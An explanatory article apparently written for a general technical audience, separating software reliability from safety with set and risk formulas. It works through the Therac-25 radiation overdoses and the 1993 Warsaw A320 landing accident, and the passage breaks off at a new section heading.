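# Software safety and software reliability as distinct properties

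## What reliability and safety mean

In engineering, a system's reliability is the probability that it performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Its safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by the system in its setting, whether or not the system met its requirements. A system can have either property without the other. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software in dangerous systems for some four decades, illustrates this with a gun in a column for Communications of the ACM. When a shooter fires the gun in an empty desert, aiming away from herself, it is both reliable and safe. If she fires it in a crowded mall, it is just as reliable but no longer safe, because the shot may kill someone.

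### The terms

A microwave oven can illustrate the terms. A *requirement* is a statement of what the system must do, such as heat for two minutes when the user sets two minutes and presses start. The specification is the full set of requirements. A *failure* is a departure from the specification, such as staying cold or stopping after one minute. The oven's *reliability* is the chance that it works without a failure for, say, five years in an ordinary kitchen. An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss, such as a burned hand, and the oven's *safety* concerns whether it burns anyone. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. The oven's hazard is running with the door open, which hurts someone only if they are standing there. The *safe state*, in which the oven can do no serious harm, is off. An *interlock* is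 a device or check that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds, such as the switch that cuts the oven's power when the door opens.

Something fails only if it does not meet a stated or assumed requirement. In an example from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because they did everything their designers built them to do, but avoiding the crash would have required more than that.

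Safety engineers try to prevent hazards directly and accidents only indirectly, because an accident usually depends on things outside their control. John Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) uses air traffic control as an example. Two aircraft collide only if they come too close and their pilots fail to notice or fail to get out of the way. An air traffic control system cannot make pilots alert, but it can try to keep aircraft apart, so its hazard is two aircraft coming within a set distance, such as two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Rushby also explains that the definition of an accident includes the word "unplanned" because weapons are meant to destroy. Without that word, a missile destroying its target would count as an accident, just as one blowing up in storage does.

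### Two sets of behaviours

Set notation makes the distinction exact. Call everything a system does in its setting over some period a behaviour. Let $S$ be the set of possible behaviours that meet the specification, and $H$ the set of possible behaviours that pass through a hazardous state. Reliability concerns whether the system's behaviour stays in $S$, and safety concerns whether it stays out of $H$. Engineers define $S$ by writing down what they want from the system, while $H$ depends on physics and on who happens to be nearby, so there is no reason to expect the boundaries of the two sets to match. A behaviour can therefore be in both sets, only in $S$, only in $H$, or in neither.

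| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the specification** | A gun fires in an empty desert | A computer freezes a chemical plant's controls after an alarm, as its requirements say, and the reactor overheats |
| **Departs from the specification** | A car will not start in its own garage | A water heater's gas valve sticks open, its relief valve sticks shut, and the tank bursts |

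Most people picture a technical accident as something like a bursting water heater, in which parts break and somebody gets hurt. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used such a heater to illustrate fault tree analysis, a method they developed in 1961 for working back from an unwanted event to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces their diagram. A car that won't start in the garage is also unreliable, but it hurts no one, and at worst its owner is late for work.

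*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did both. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its requirements.

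In set terms, that behaviour lay in both $S$ and $H$. As far as safety is concerned, a requirement is flawed when $S \cap H$ is not empty. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists three ways a specification can come to include hazardous behaviour. The requirements may demand something dangerous, as the freeze instruction did in the reactor. They may omit something that safety needs, so that a program which never does it still counts as correct. Or the program may do something extra and dangerous that no requirement mentions. The last two are gaps in the requirements, which are harder to spot in a written specification than a bad instruction.

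Leveson argues that a whole system, not only its components, can be reliable but unsafe. This is her answer to the objection that the reactor as a whole failed, since nobody wanted it to vent. Her example is a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals, which is its mission, while continually releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. She separates the mission from the constraints on how the plant may pursue it, and treats not poisoning the neighbours as a constraint. This distinction works, but it depends on how people write the specification. If the owners had included the constraint as a requirement, the polluting plant would be unreliable too. Some engineers go further and treat safety as a kind of reliability that counts only dangerous failures.

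People can also be unreliable but safe, or reliable but unsafe. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that operators who ignore a procedure are, strictly speaking, unreliable, but have often prevented accidents by doing so because the procedure was unsafe in the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators followed the instructions from their training, which contributed to the accident.

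Whether an accident involves a component failure also determines which methods of analysis can find it beforehand. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard technique since the 1950s, analysts list a system's components, consider how each might fail and trace the consequences. Thomas draws two overlapping circles, one for scenarios that involve a failure and one for unsafe scenarios. An analyst who starts from failures spends effort on many that harm no one, such as a stuck valve that shuts a plant down unnecessarily, and misses unsafe scenarios in which nothing has failed, such as the one at the English reactor.

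### The two measures

Reliability has a standard formula. If $T$ is the time at which a unit first fails, and $F(t)$ is the probability that it has failed by time $t$, then

$$R(t) = P(T > t) = 1 - F(t)$$

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of car fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a common model for parts that wear. The fraction that has failed after $t$ hours of use is $F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/8000)^{1.5}}$. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours after five years. $F(4000) = 0.298$, so about 30% of the pumps will have failed by then, and the reliability $R$ is about 0.70.

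The formula doesn't depend on what happens after the pump stops. A pump that fails in a driveway and one that fails in the fast lane at night each enter the calculation as a single value of $T$. For the purpose of assessing reliability, NIST treats a catastrophic failure "no differently" from a reading on a factory tool that drifts slightly out of specification. Where lives are at stake, it advises planning for more test units and more test time, which makes the estimate of $R(t)$ more certain but doesn't change the quantity being estimated. Reliability engineers often call the rate at which surviving units fail the "hazard rate", which can be confusing because "hazard" there means only failure.

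The usual measure on the safety side is risk. List the kinds of accident that could happen, give each a probability $p_i$ and a severity $s_i$, and add up:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Because risk depends on the severity of harm as well as the chance of failure, the more reliable of two things can carry the higher risk. *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares a unicyclist with a skydiver. The unicyclist falls often but lands on his feet or takes a tumble, so the overall risk is low. The skydiver's parachute hardly ever fails, but a failure may kill him, and the commission calls that risk moderate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the unicyclist falls on half of his rides, with a severity of 1 for a scrape, and the parachute fails once in 100,000 jumps, with a severity of 1,000,000 for a death. The reliabilities are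 0.5 for the unicyclist and 0.99999 for the parachute. Multiplying the chance of failure by its severity gives a risk of 0.5 for the ride and 10 for the jump, which is twenty times as high.

An engineer can therefore improve one measure and worsen the other. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. In the formula, $p$ falls and $s$ rises, so their product can rise or fall.

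The two sets give a precise relation between the measures. A hazardous behaviour either stays within the specification or departs from it, and the probability of departing over the period is $1 - R(t)$. So

$$P(H) \le P(H \cap S) + 1 - R(t)$$

If the specification contains no hazardous behaviour, the first term on the right is zero, and a reliability very close to 1 guarantees that hazards are rare. If it does contain some, improving $R(t)$ will not reduce that term. A low $R(t)$ does not prove that the system is dangerous either, because all the failures may be harmless, like that of the car in the garage. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

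Risk also has weaknesses as a measure. Calculating it requires putting scrapes and deaths on one scale, and the sum covers only the accidents that somebody thought to list. Leveson sharply criticizes the second weakness in her *Communications of the ACM* column. She reports having examined hundreds of accident reports, and says that virtually every one concerned a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. Her sample is biased, since accident reports leave out the plants where such assessments turned out right. But the English reactor shows how an assessment can miss an accident. If anyone had thought of that sequence of events in advance, they would probably have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve, rather than estimate the probability of the sequence.

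### Two traditions

The two measures arose from different engineering problems. Reliability engineering grew up after the Second World War around military electronics, which broke down too often. System safety, the discipline of finding and removing hazards, came out of the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s. According to Leveson's white paper, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In an Air Force story from that period, the designers of a silo elevator sized its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. They had not considered that in an exercise the fuelled missile would have to be brought back down. The first attempt to lower one went well until the last five feet, when the drive mechanism lost its hold and the missile dropped. This was a requirements error, made well before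 computers ran such machinery.

Rushby's survey contrasts safety engineering with what he calls the dependability approach, which grew out of fault-tolerant computing. The dependability approach "tries to maximize the extent to which the system works well", while safety engineering "tries to minimize the extent to which it can fail badly". He admits that this is close to caricature, but it explains why each side finds its own approach obvious. The flight controls of an aircraft in the air have no safe alternative to normal service, so the task is almost entirely to keep that service going. For a weapon, preventing accidental release matters more than almost anything else, so it makes sense to start from that event and work backwards. Rushby's main objection to the dependability approach is that it defines every kind of trouble as a departure from the required service. It therefore cannot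 account for a system that operates correctly but is still unsafe, unless the required service includes real requirements that nobody wrote down.

### What software changes

The fuel pumps' failure rate follows a smooth curve because metal wears, but software does not wear out. A program that behaves dangerously today would have done so on the day of its release, given the same inputs and internal state, so the fault was there from the start. The fault is either in the design and code, where the program departs from its specification, or in the specification itself. A program can still have a failure rate, because the inputs that expose its faults turn up more or less at random in use. That rate depends on the mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile, as much as on the program.

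Redundancy protects less well against software faults than against hardware wear. A second pump is good protection against wear in the first because the two are unlikely to fail at the same time, but a second copy of a program has every fault of the original. Rushby cites several experiments that contradicted the assumption that failures in separately written versions are uncorrelated. If the teams writing those versions work from the same flawed specification, they may all implement it correctly and still create the same hazard.

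Software cannot hurt anyone by itself, since it only outputs bits. Whether those bits do harm depends on the machine that receives them. Leveson's example is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

Testing provides limited evidence that software is safe, partly because there are too many possibilities to cover. By one estimate, TCAS, the system that warns airliners of an impending collision, has $10^{40}$ possible states. A more serious problem is that a test compares a program with its requirements, so a program that carries out a dangerous requirement passes. Thomas attributes the majority of software-related accidents to flawed requirements. Leveson attributes virtually all of them to this cause, and adds that among the hundreds she has seen,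 none came from faulty coding of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". Her claim depends heavily on the word "complete", because after an accident an investigator can nearly always name a requirement that would have ruled it out. One investigator may therefore count an event as a coding error while another counts it as a missing requirement. Thomas's claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to make a reliability figure for software poor evidence of safety when nobody has checked the requirements for hazards.

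## The Therac-25: trusted software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the effects. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left out hardware interlocks that its earlier machines had and relied on software instead. Nearly all treatments went normally, which is partly why the accidents went on for so long.

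No government held a formal inquiry. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get AECL's records of how it developed the software, so they inferred much about the company's practices from its correspondence.

### The machine and its predecessors

A medical accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Electrons reach only fairly shallow tissue, so to treat deeper tumours the machine fires them at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays.

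In electron mode, magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area so that no spot receives too much. In X-ray mode, the beam hits the target, producing X-rays that pass through a cone-shaped flattener, which evens out the dose across the field. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that the electron current has to be about 100 times as strong as in electron mode.

The equipment for each mode sits on a turntable, which rotates the right set into the path of the beam. A third position, called field light, uses a mirror and an ordinary light to show the operator where the beam would land. The beam should never come on in that position, so the designers put nothing there to measure it. Three microswitches signal the turntable's position to the computer.

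The machine is dangerous when it runs at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position. With no target or flattener in the way, the electrons go straight into the patient at about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. Simulations of one accident gave doses of up to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

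AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electron beams. Each was an existing CGR machine with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer and kept its standard interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks protected against unsafe operation of the rest of the machine.

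AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The computer now both moved the turntable and checked that it had moved. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. The commercial version came out in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven.

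### The six overdoses

The doses below are approximate. Clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses because the software set the starting pulse rate differently on each machine.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
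| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons repaired |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
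| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications, while terminally ill with cancer |

In Marietta the patient told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers called back and said it could not.

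The machine's displays did not reveal the overdoses. In Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and showed that it had delivered no dose, so the operator pressed "P" for "proceed". The same thing happened four more times. At Tyler in March 1986 the screen read "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The beam was so intense that it had saturated the instruments that measure the dose, and they gave a low reading. The clinic's documentation did not explain the code. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The operator pressed "P", and the second exposure hit the patient as he was getting off the table to look for help. She could not see or hear him from the control room, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

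Operators routinely pressed "P" to continue. The machine stopped often, usually because the dose was slightly low, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such malfunctions on some days. The Therac-25 was unreliable in the everyday sense, but none of these failures had ever hurt anyone, so operators had become used to carrying on after a warning.

### The data-entry race at Tyler

After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, to reproduce Malfunction 54. They eventually succeeded and found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed. The next day, an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly.

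The software ran several tasks at once, and these communicated through shared variables with no real synchronisation. A fault of this kind is called a race condition, because the result depends on which task gets to a variable first. From the account that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened:

1. The operator types "x" for X-rays, out of habit, when the prescription calls for "e", for electrons. She moves the cursor down to the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task records that data entry is complete.
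2. The data-entry task looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The operator notices her mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line, all within those eight seconds.
4. Another task reads the corrected mode and turns the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry task finishes with the magnets without registering the correction. It sees that data entry is complete and hands over to the next phase, so it never looks up the settings for electrons.
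6. The screen shows electron mode and "beam ready". The operator turns on the beam, and the machine fires with its X-ray settings while the turntable is in the electron position.

The programmer had tried to handle corrections like this one. A timing routine, which ran once for each magnet, checked for edits and was supposed to abandon the setup if it found one. But it checked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its first run. The program therefore caught corrections made while it was setting the first magnet but missed any made while it was setting the others. AECL fixed this flaw by switching the flag off after the last magnet instead. The variable that marked data entry as complete had a related error that also needed fixing. It showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and the operator might since have moved it away.

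No other part of the program seems to have compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. On a machine with hardware interlocks, that omission would have mattered much less.

### The same error in the Therac-20

At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had a Therac-20 that blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. The trouble would then disappear for months. This had gone on since the centre acquired the machine. When Borger heard about the Tyler accidents, he tried some of the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription and found that certain sequences blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error as at Tyler.

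On the Therac-20 in Chicago, that error repeatedly stopped the machine and interrupted lessons, but it hurt nobody because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. On the Therac-25 in Tyler, the same error went unnoticed for two years, while the clinic treated more than 500 patients, and then caused two fatal overdoses within three weeks. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident research gets, since the two machines shared a fault and differed in their protection.

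The comparison also weakens the argument that software with a good record is safe to reuse. The Therac-20 had a good record because its circuits kept the program's errors from causing harm, and the program loses that protection when it is moved to a machine without those circuits. It is unclear how far AECL consciously relied on that record, since its quality assurance manager apparently did not know until after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained any Therac-20 routines.

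### The counter at Yakima

The fault behind the 1987 accident was in a different part of the program. The operator at Yakima had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. A "set" command, given by button or keyboard, should then have moved the turntable back for treatment.

While the machine waits during setup, a routine runs several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. A separate task checks the turntable's position only if Class3 is not zero, and blocks the beam if the position is wrong.

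Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. After $n$ passes its value was therefore

$$n \bmod 256$$

and on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero. The operator gave the "set" command at just such a moment. The program skipped the check, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and no target in place. The console showed no dose, the machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator pressed "P". The patient should have received 86 rads in all. To correct the fault, AECL had the routine store a fixed number other than zero on each pass, instead of counting.

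Leveson and Turner also describe this as a type of race condition. A course handout from NYU (2026) disagrees, and reduces the fault to a few lines of code running as a single task to show that it does not depend on two tasks competing. The handout seems right, because perfect synchronisation would have prevented the error at Tyler but would not have stopped the counter from rolling over.

Nobody can now establish which errors caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, the FDA official who handled the case, thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. The machine's behaviour and the injuries were similar, and Leveson and Turner agree that software is the more likely explanation for that accident. AECL had reached a different conclusion at the time and included a numerical estimate with it.

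### The manufacturer's numbers

In March 1983, before any of the accidents, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. In the tree, AECL assigned a probability of $10^{-11}$ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure.

The analysts' stated assumptions help explain the figures. They attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances, such as an alpha particle corrupting a stored value. They excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They also noted, correctly, that software does not wear out. They were treating the computer as a piece of electronics, for which very small probabilities might be reasonable. The analysis could not have assigned any probability to the faults at Tyler and Yakima, because those were programming errors.

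AECL also tested the software less than the word "extensive" suggests. Its quality assurance manager testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. He told a meeting of users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers suspected that one of the turntable's microswitches had briefly failed. They could not reproduce the failure, and the company told the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". It redesigned the switch logic so that one faulty switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position for the turntable, and changed the software to keep better track of the turntable. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders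 of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the probability of a microswitch failing, typically $10^{-5}$, combined with the other interlocks. That arithmetic could be perfectly correct for the switches. But if an overdose can come from either a switch or the software, and both causes are rare, its probability is roughly

$$P = p_{\text{switch}} + p_{\text{software}}$$

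Dividing the first term by 100,000 makes the machine 100,000 times safer only if the second term is negligible. If most of the risk came from software, as it probably did, $P$ hardly changed.

The figure also led hospital staff to rule out the accelerator as the cause of a patient's injury. The first Yakima patient received her overdose on a machine that AECL had modified three months before. The staff saw a striped burn on her hip and looked hard for an explanation, even X-raying the heating pad she slept with to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later explained that, after an improvement of five orders of magnitude, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

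AECL redid its safety analysis after the accidents and assigned every kind of software error a generic failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, based on the software's performance to date. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the estimate for selecting the wrong energy had risen ten-million-fold. The new analysis at least allowed for software failure. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, objects that a single rate for all software errors makes no more sense than a single rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

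### Uneventful treatments as evidence

Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, calls the Therac-25's software "highly reliable" because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. In her view, AECL assumed the software was safe because it was reliable, and grew complacent. "Highly reliable" is too strong for a machine that could stop 40 times in a day. Dangerous failures had been rare, and AECL was relying on the absence of accidents so far.

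That absence was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose every treatment carries the same small probability $p$ of an overdose. The chance of getting through $n$ treatments without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A machine that overdoses someone once in 20,000 treatments on average therefore has a 37% chance of completing its first 20,000 without an accident. If the fault tree's figure of $4 \times 10^{-9}$ was meant per treatment, AECL would have needed about 750 million treatments without an error of that kind to support it with 95% confidence.

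The formula also assumes that $p$ is constant, but at Tyler it changed. Only a fast correction triggered the fault, and the operator typed faster as she gained experience. The treatments she gave while learning were safe, but the machine became dangerous as she grew more skilled. The operational profile had changed, although the program and the prescriptions had not.

The machine's safety record also looked better than it was because accidents went unrecognized or hospitals were not told about them. The Marietta patient's doctors first attributed her burn to her disease or an ordinary reaction, and kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. In February 1986 AECL assured Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it had sent an engineer to investigate the one in Hamilton and the Marietta patient had sued it three months earlier. At Tyler, according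 to Hager, AECL's staff again told him that they knew of no overexposures.

Inferring safety from reliability was once reasonable. Leveson (2017) points out in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that engineers could once test an electromechanical system almost exhaustively and remove its design errors before anyone used it. Only random wear remained, so a reliable machine was usually a safe one. The same inference fails for software because testing can't find all the design errors.

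The same article recommends the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which bars probabilities from safety decisions and accepts only verifiable facts. Before creating the programme in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years, it lost none that SUBSAFE covered. Like AECL's argument, this one relies on an uneventful record, but it is much stronger. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 18 submarines in that time, so the improvement can hardly be luck. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from banning probabilities, since the Navy changed a good deal else over that half century.

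### The fixes

People had been asking for independent hardware since the second accident. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended fitting a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position without involving the computer. In November Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for the same, and also asked that any dose-rate malfunction end the treatment instead of letting the operator continue by pressing "P". AECL did not fit the sensor, and only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. Four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report.

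AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by sending users a letter that told them not to use the cursor-up key, and to pull off its key cap and tape the switch underneath open. The FDA rejected the letter for describing neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a proper plan for correcting it. AECL revised the plan five times over the next fourteen months. After the 1987 accident at Yakima, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the recommendation stood until August.

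The final plan corrected both known faults and made more than twenty other changes to the software. The hardware additions matter more here:

- A single-pulse shutdown circuit, which cuts the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, independently of the software. The old arrangement waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
- The potentiometer on the turntable, with a display that operators could see.
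- An interlock tied to one of the bending magnets, to ensure that the target and flattener are in place in X-ray mode.

AECL also blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, and made every dose-related fault end the treatment.

The shutdown circuit responds to radiation, so its designers did not need to know which error might cause an overdose. AECL proposed it in June 1986 because of the Tyler accidents, before anyone knew about the counter fault behind the Yakima overdose, but had not installed it when that overdose happened. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose. If he was right, a protection meant for one fault would also have worked against another that nobody had found. However, he had an interest in defending the plan, and the FDA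 still insisted on adding a hardware interlock for the turntable.

An outside consultant also inspected the code for the most hazardous functions and found no path through the program that would cause an error in spreading the beam or selecting its energy. Because the code was so complex and time was so short, AECL had little confidence in that result and fitted both functions with interlocks independent of the computer. Miller, at the FDA, reasoned similarly. He wrote in 1987 that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident, so testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator's timing, and the design had to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe.

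### Coding errors and requirements

The overdoses fell outside $S$, the set of behaviours that meet the specification, and inside $H$, the set of hazardous behaviours. The operator selected electrons and the screen confirmed the choice, but the machine fired with its X-ray settings. The Therac-25 therefore resembles the water heater that bursts, rather than the chemical reactor whose computer followed the instructions its programmers had been given. The case is strong evidence that software can fail very rarely and still be unsafe. It isn't evidence that software can be unsafe while working correctly, although people often cite it for that claim. Each overdose was a dangerous failure, so the case is consistent with the view that safety is reliability counted over dangerous failures.

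In 1993, Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved" and added that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements. Leveson has since put the point more strongly. By 2017 she was writing that nearly all accidents involving software had come from flawed requirements, and in a 2020 *Communications of the ACM* column she wrote that no accident she had seen came from faulty coding of complete and safe requirements.

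The last statement is hard to reconcile with the first unless the Therac-25's requirements were deficient. They arguably were. FDA reviewers complained that the software's specifications were apparently not well documented, so there may have been no complete set of requirements to implement. Nobody seems to have required the program to compare the beam settings with the turntable's position, a check that would have caught the error at Tyler. A complete set of requirements for the whole machine would surely have required that no single software error could injure a patient. The Therac-20 in effect met that requirement, and the same error did no harm there.

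The Yakima counter is harder to reconcile with Leveson's 2020 claim. The program already contained a check meant to block the beam when the turntable was in the wrong position, but the code skipped it on one pass in 256. Probably nothing added to the software specification would have prevented that, other than an instruction to implement the check correctly. If the missing hardware interlock counts as a gap in the machine's requirements, then "complete" is defined so broadly that no accident could contradict the claim.

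The 1993 wording fits the evidence better. The Therac-25 had coding errors, and they killed people because AECL had removed the hardware interlocks that made such errors harmless. It therefore doesn't show that software can contribute to an accident while meeting its requirements. Other cases do, such as the 1993 landing at Warsaw and the 1999 loss of a spacecraft at Mars.

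## Warsaw 1993 and Mars 1999: software that followed its requirements

In Warsaw in 1993, an airliner's software did not register a landing until nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, and the aircraft ran off the end. In 1999, a spacecraft's software most probably registered a landing while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface of Mars, and shut down the engines. Both programs followed their written requirements, whereas the Therac-25 fired with settings its operator had not chosen.

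### How the A320 registered a landing

Pilots slow an airliner on the runway with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and reduce its lift, so the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels and the brakes can work effectively. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards.

Either device can be catastrophic if it deploys in flight. Full spoilers take away the aircraft's lift, and a reverser on one side can make it uncontrollable. In May 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore put an interlock between the pilot's levers and these devices. *Requirement Generation* (2018), by engineers at Embraer and MIT, describes such a "vetoing logic" for reversers, which depends on the aircraft's speed, the weight on its wheels and the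 position of its spoilers.

The official account of the Warsaw accident, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the Airbus A320's conditions:

- Ground spoilers, once selected, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg.
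- Thrust reversers, once selected, deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

Let $C_L$ and $C_R$ mean that the left and right shock absorbers are compressed, and $W_L$ and $W_R$ that the wheels on each side are turning fast enough. With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the logic was

$$\text{spoilers} = (C_L \land C_R) \lor (W_L \land W_R), \qquad \text{reversers} = C_L \land C_R$$

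The pilots could not override either condition. The wheel brakes had a separate one, which also depended on the wheels spinning up.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board, as a storm front crossed the airport. Pilots ahead of it had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew added a margin to the normal approach speed of 130 knots, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and the speed then rose to 159 knots just before landing. The tower had reported a light wind, partly from ahead, but the front had since changed the wind's direction. The aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10 knots.

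The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right leg touched first. The flight recorder shows what followed:

| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right leg compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Pilot moves the reverser levers to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left leg compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers reach full extension |
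| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left leg compressed. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

The wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimated from the recorded data that when the nose wheel touched, at 149 knots, the wings held up 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main legs took at least 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 per leg. Leyman calculated that even a level landing at that speed would have meant a delay of about four seconds.

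The wheel-speed condition did not release the spoilers either. The runway was under several millimetres of water and the worn tyres carried little weight, so they aquaplaned, sliding over the water without spinning up. Leyman, unlike the Main Commission, says one fast-turning wheel on the ground was enough to meet this condition. That would make aquaplaning a more important cause, because the right wheel alone could have released the spoilers if it had gripped.

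The logic was also circular in these conditions, because raising the spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but they could not rise until that weight was there.

### The assumption behind the A320's logic

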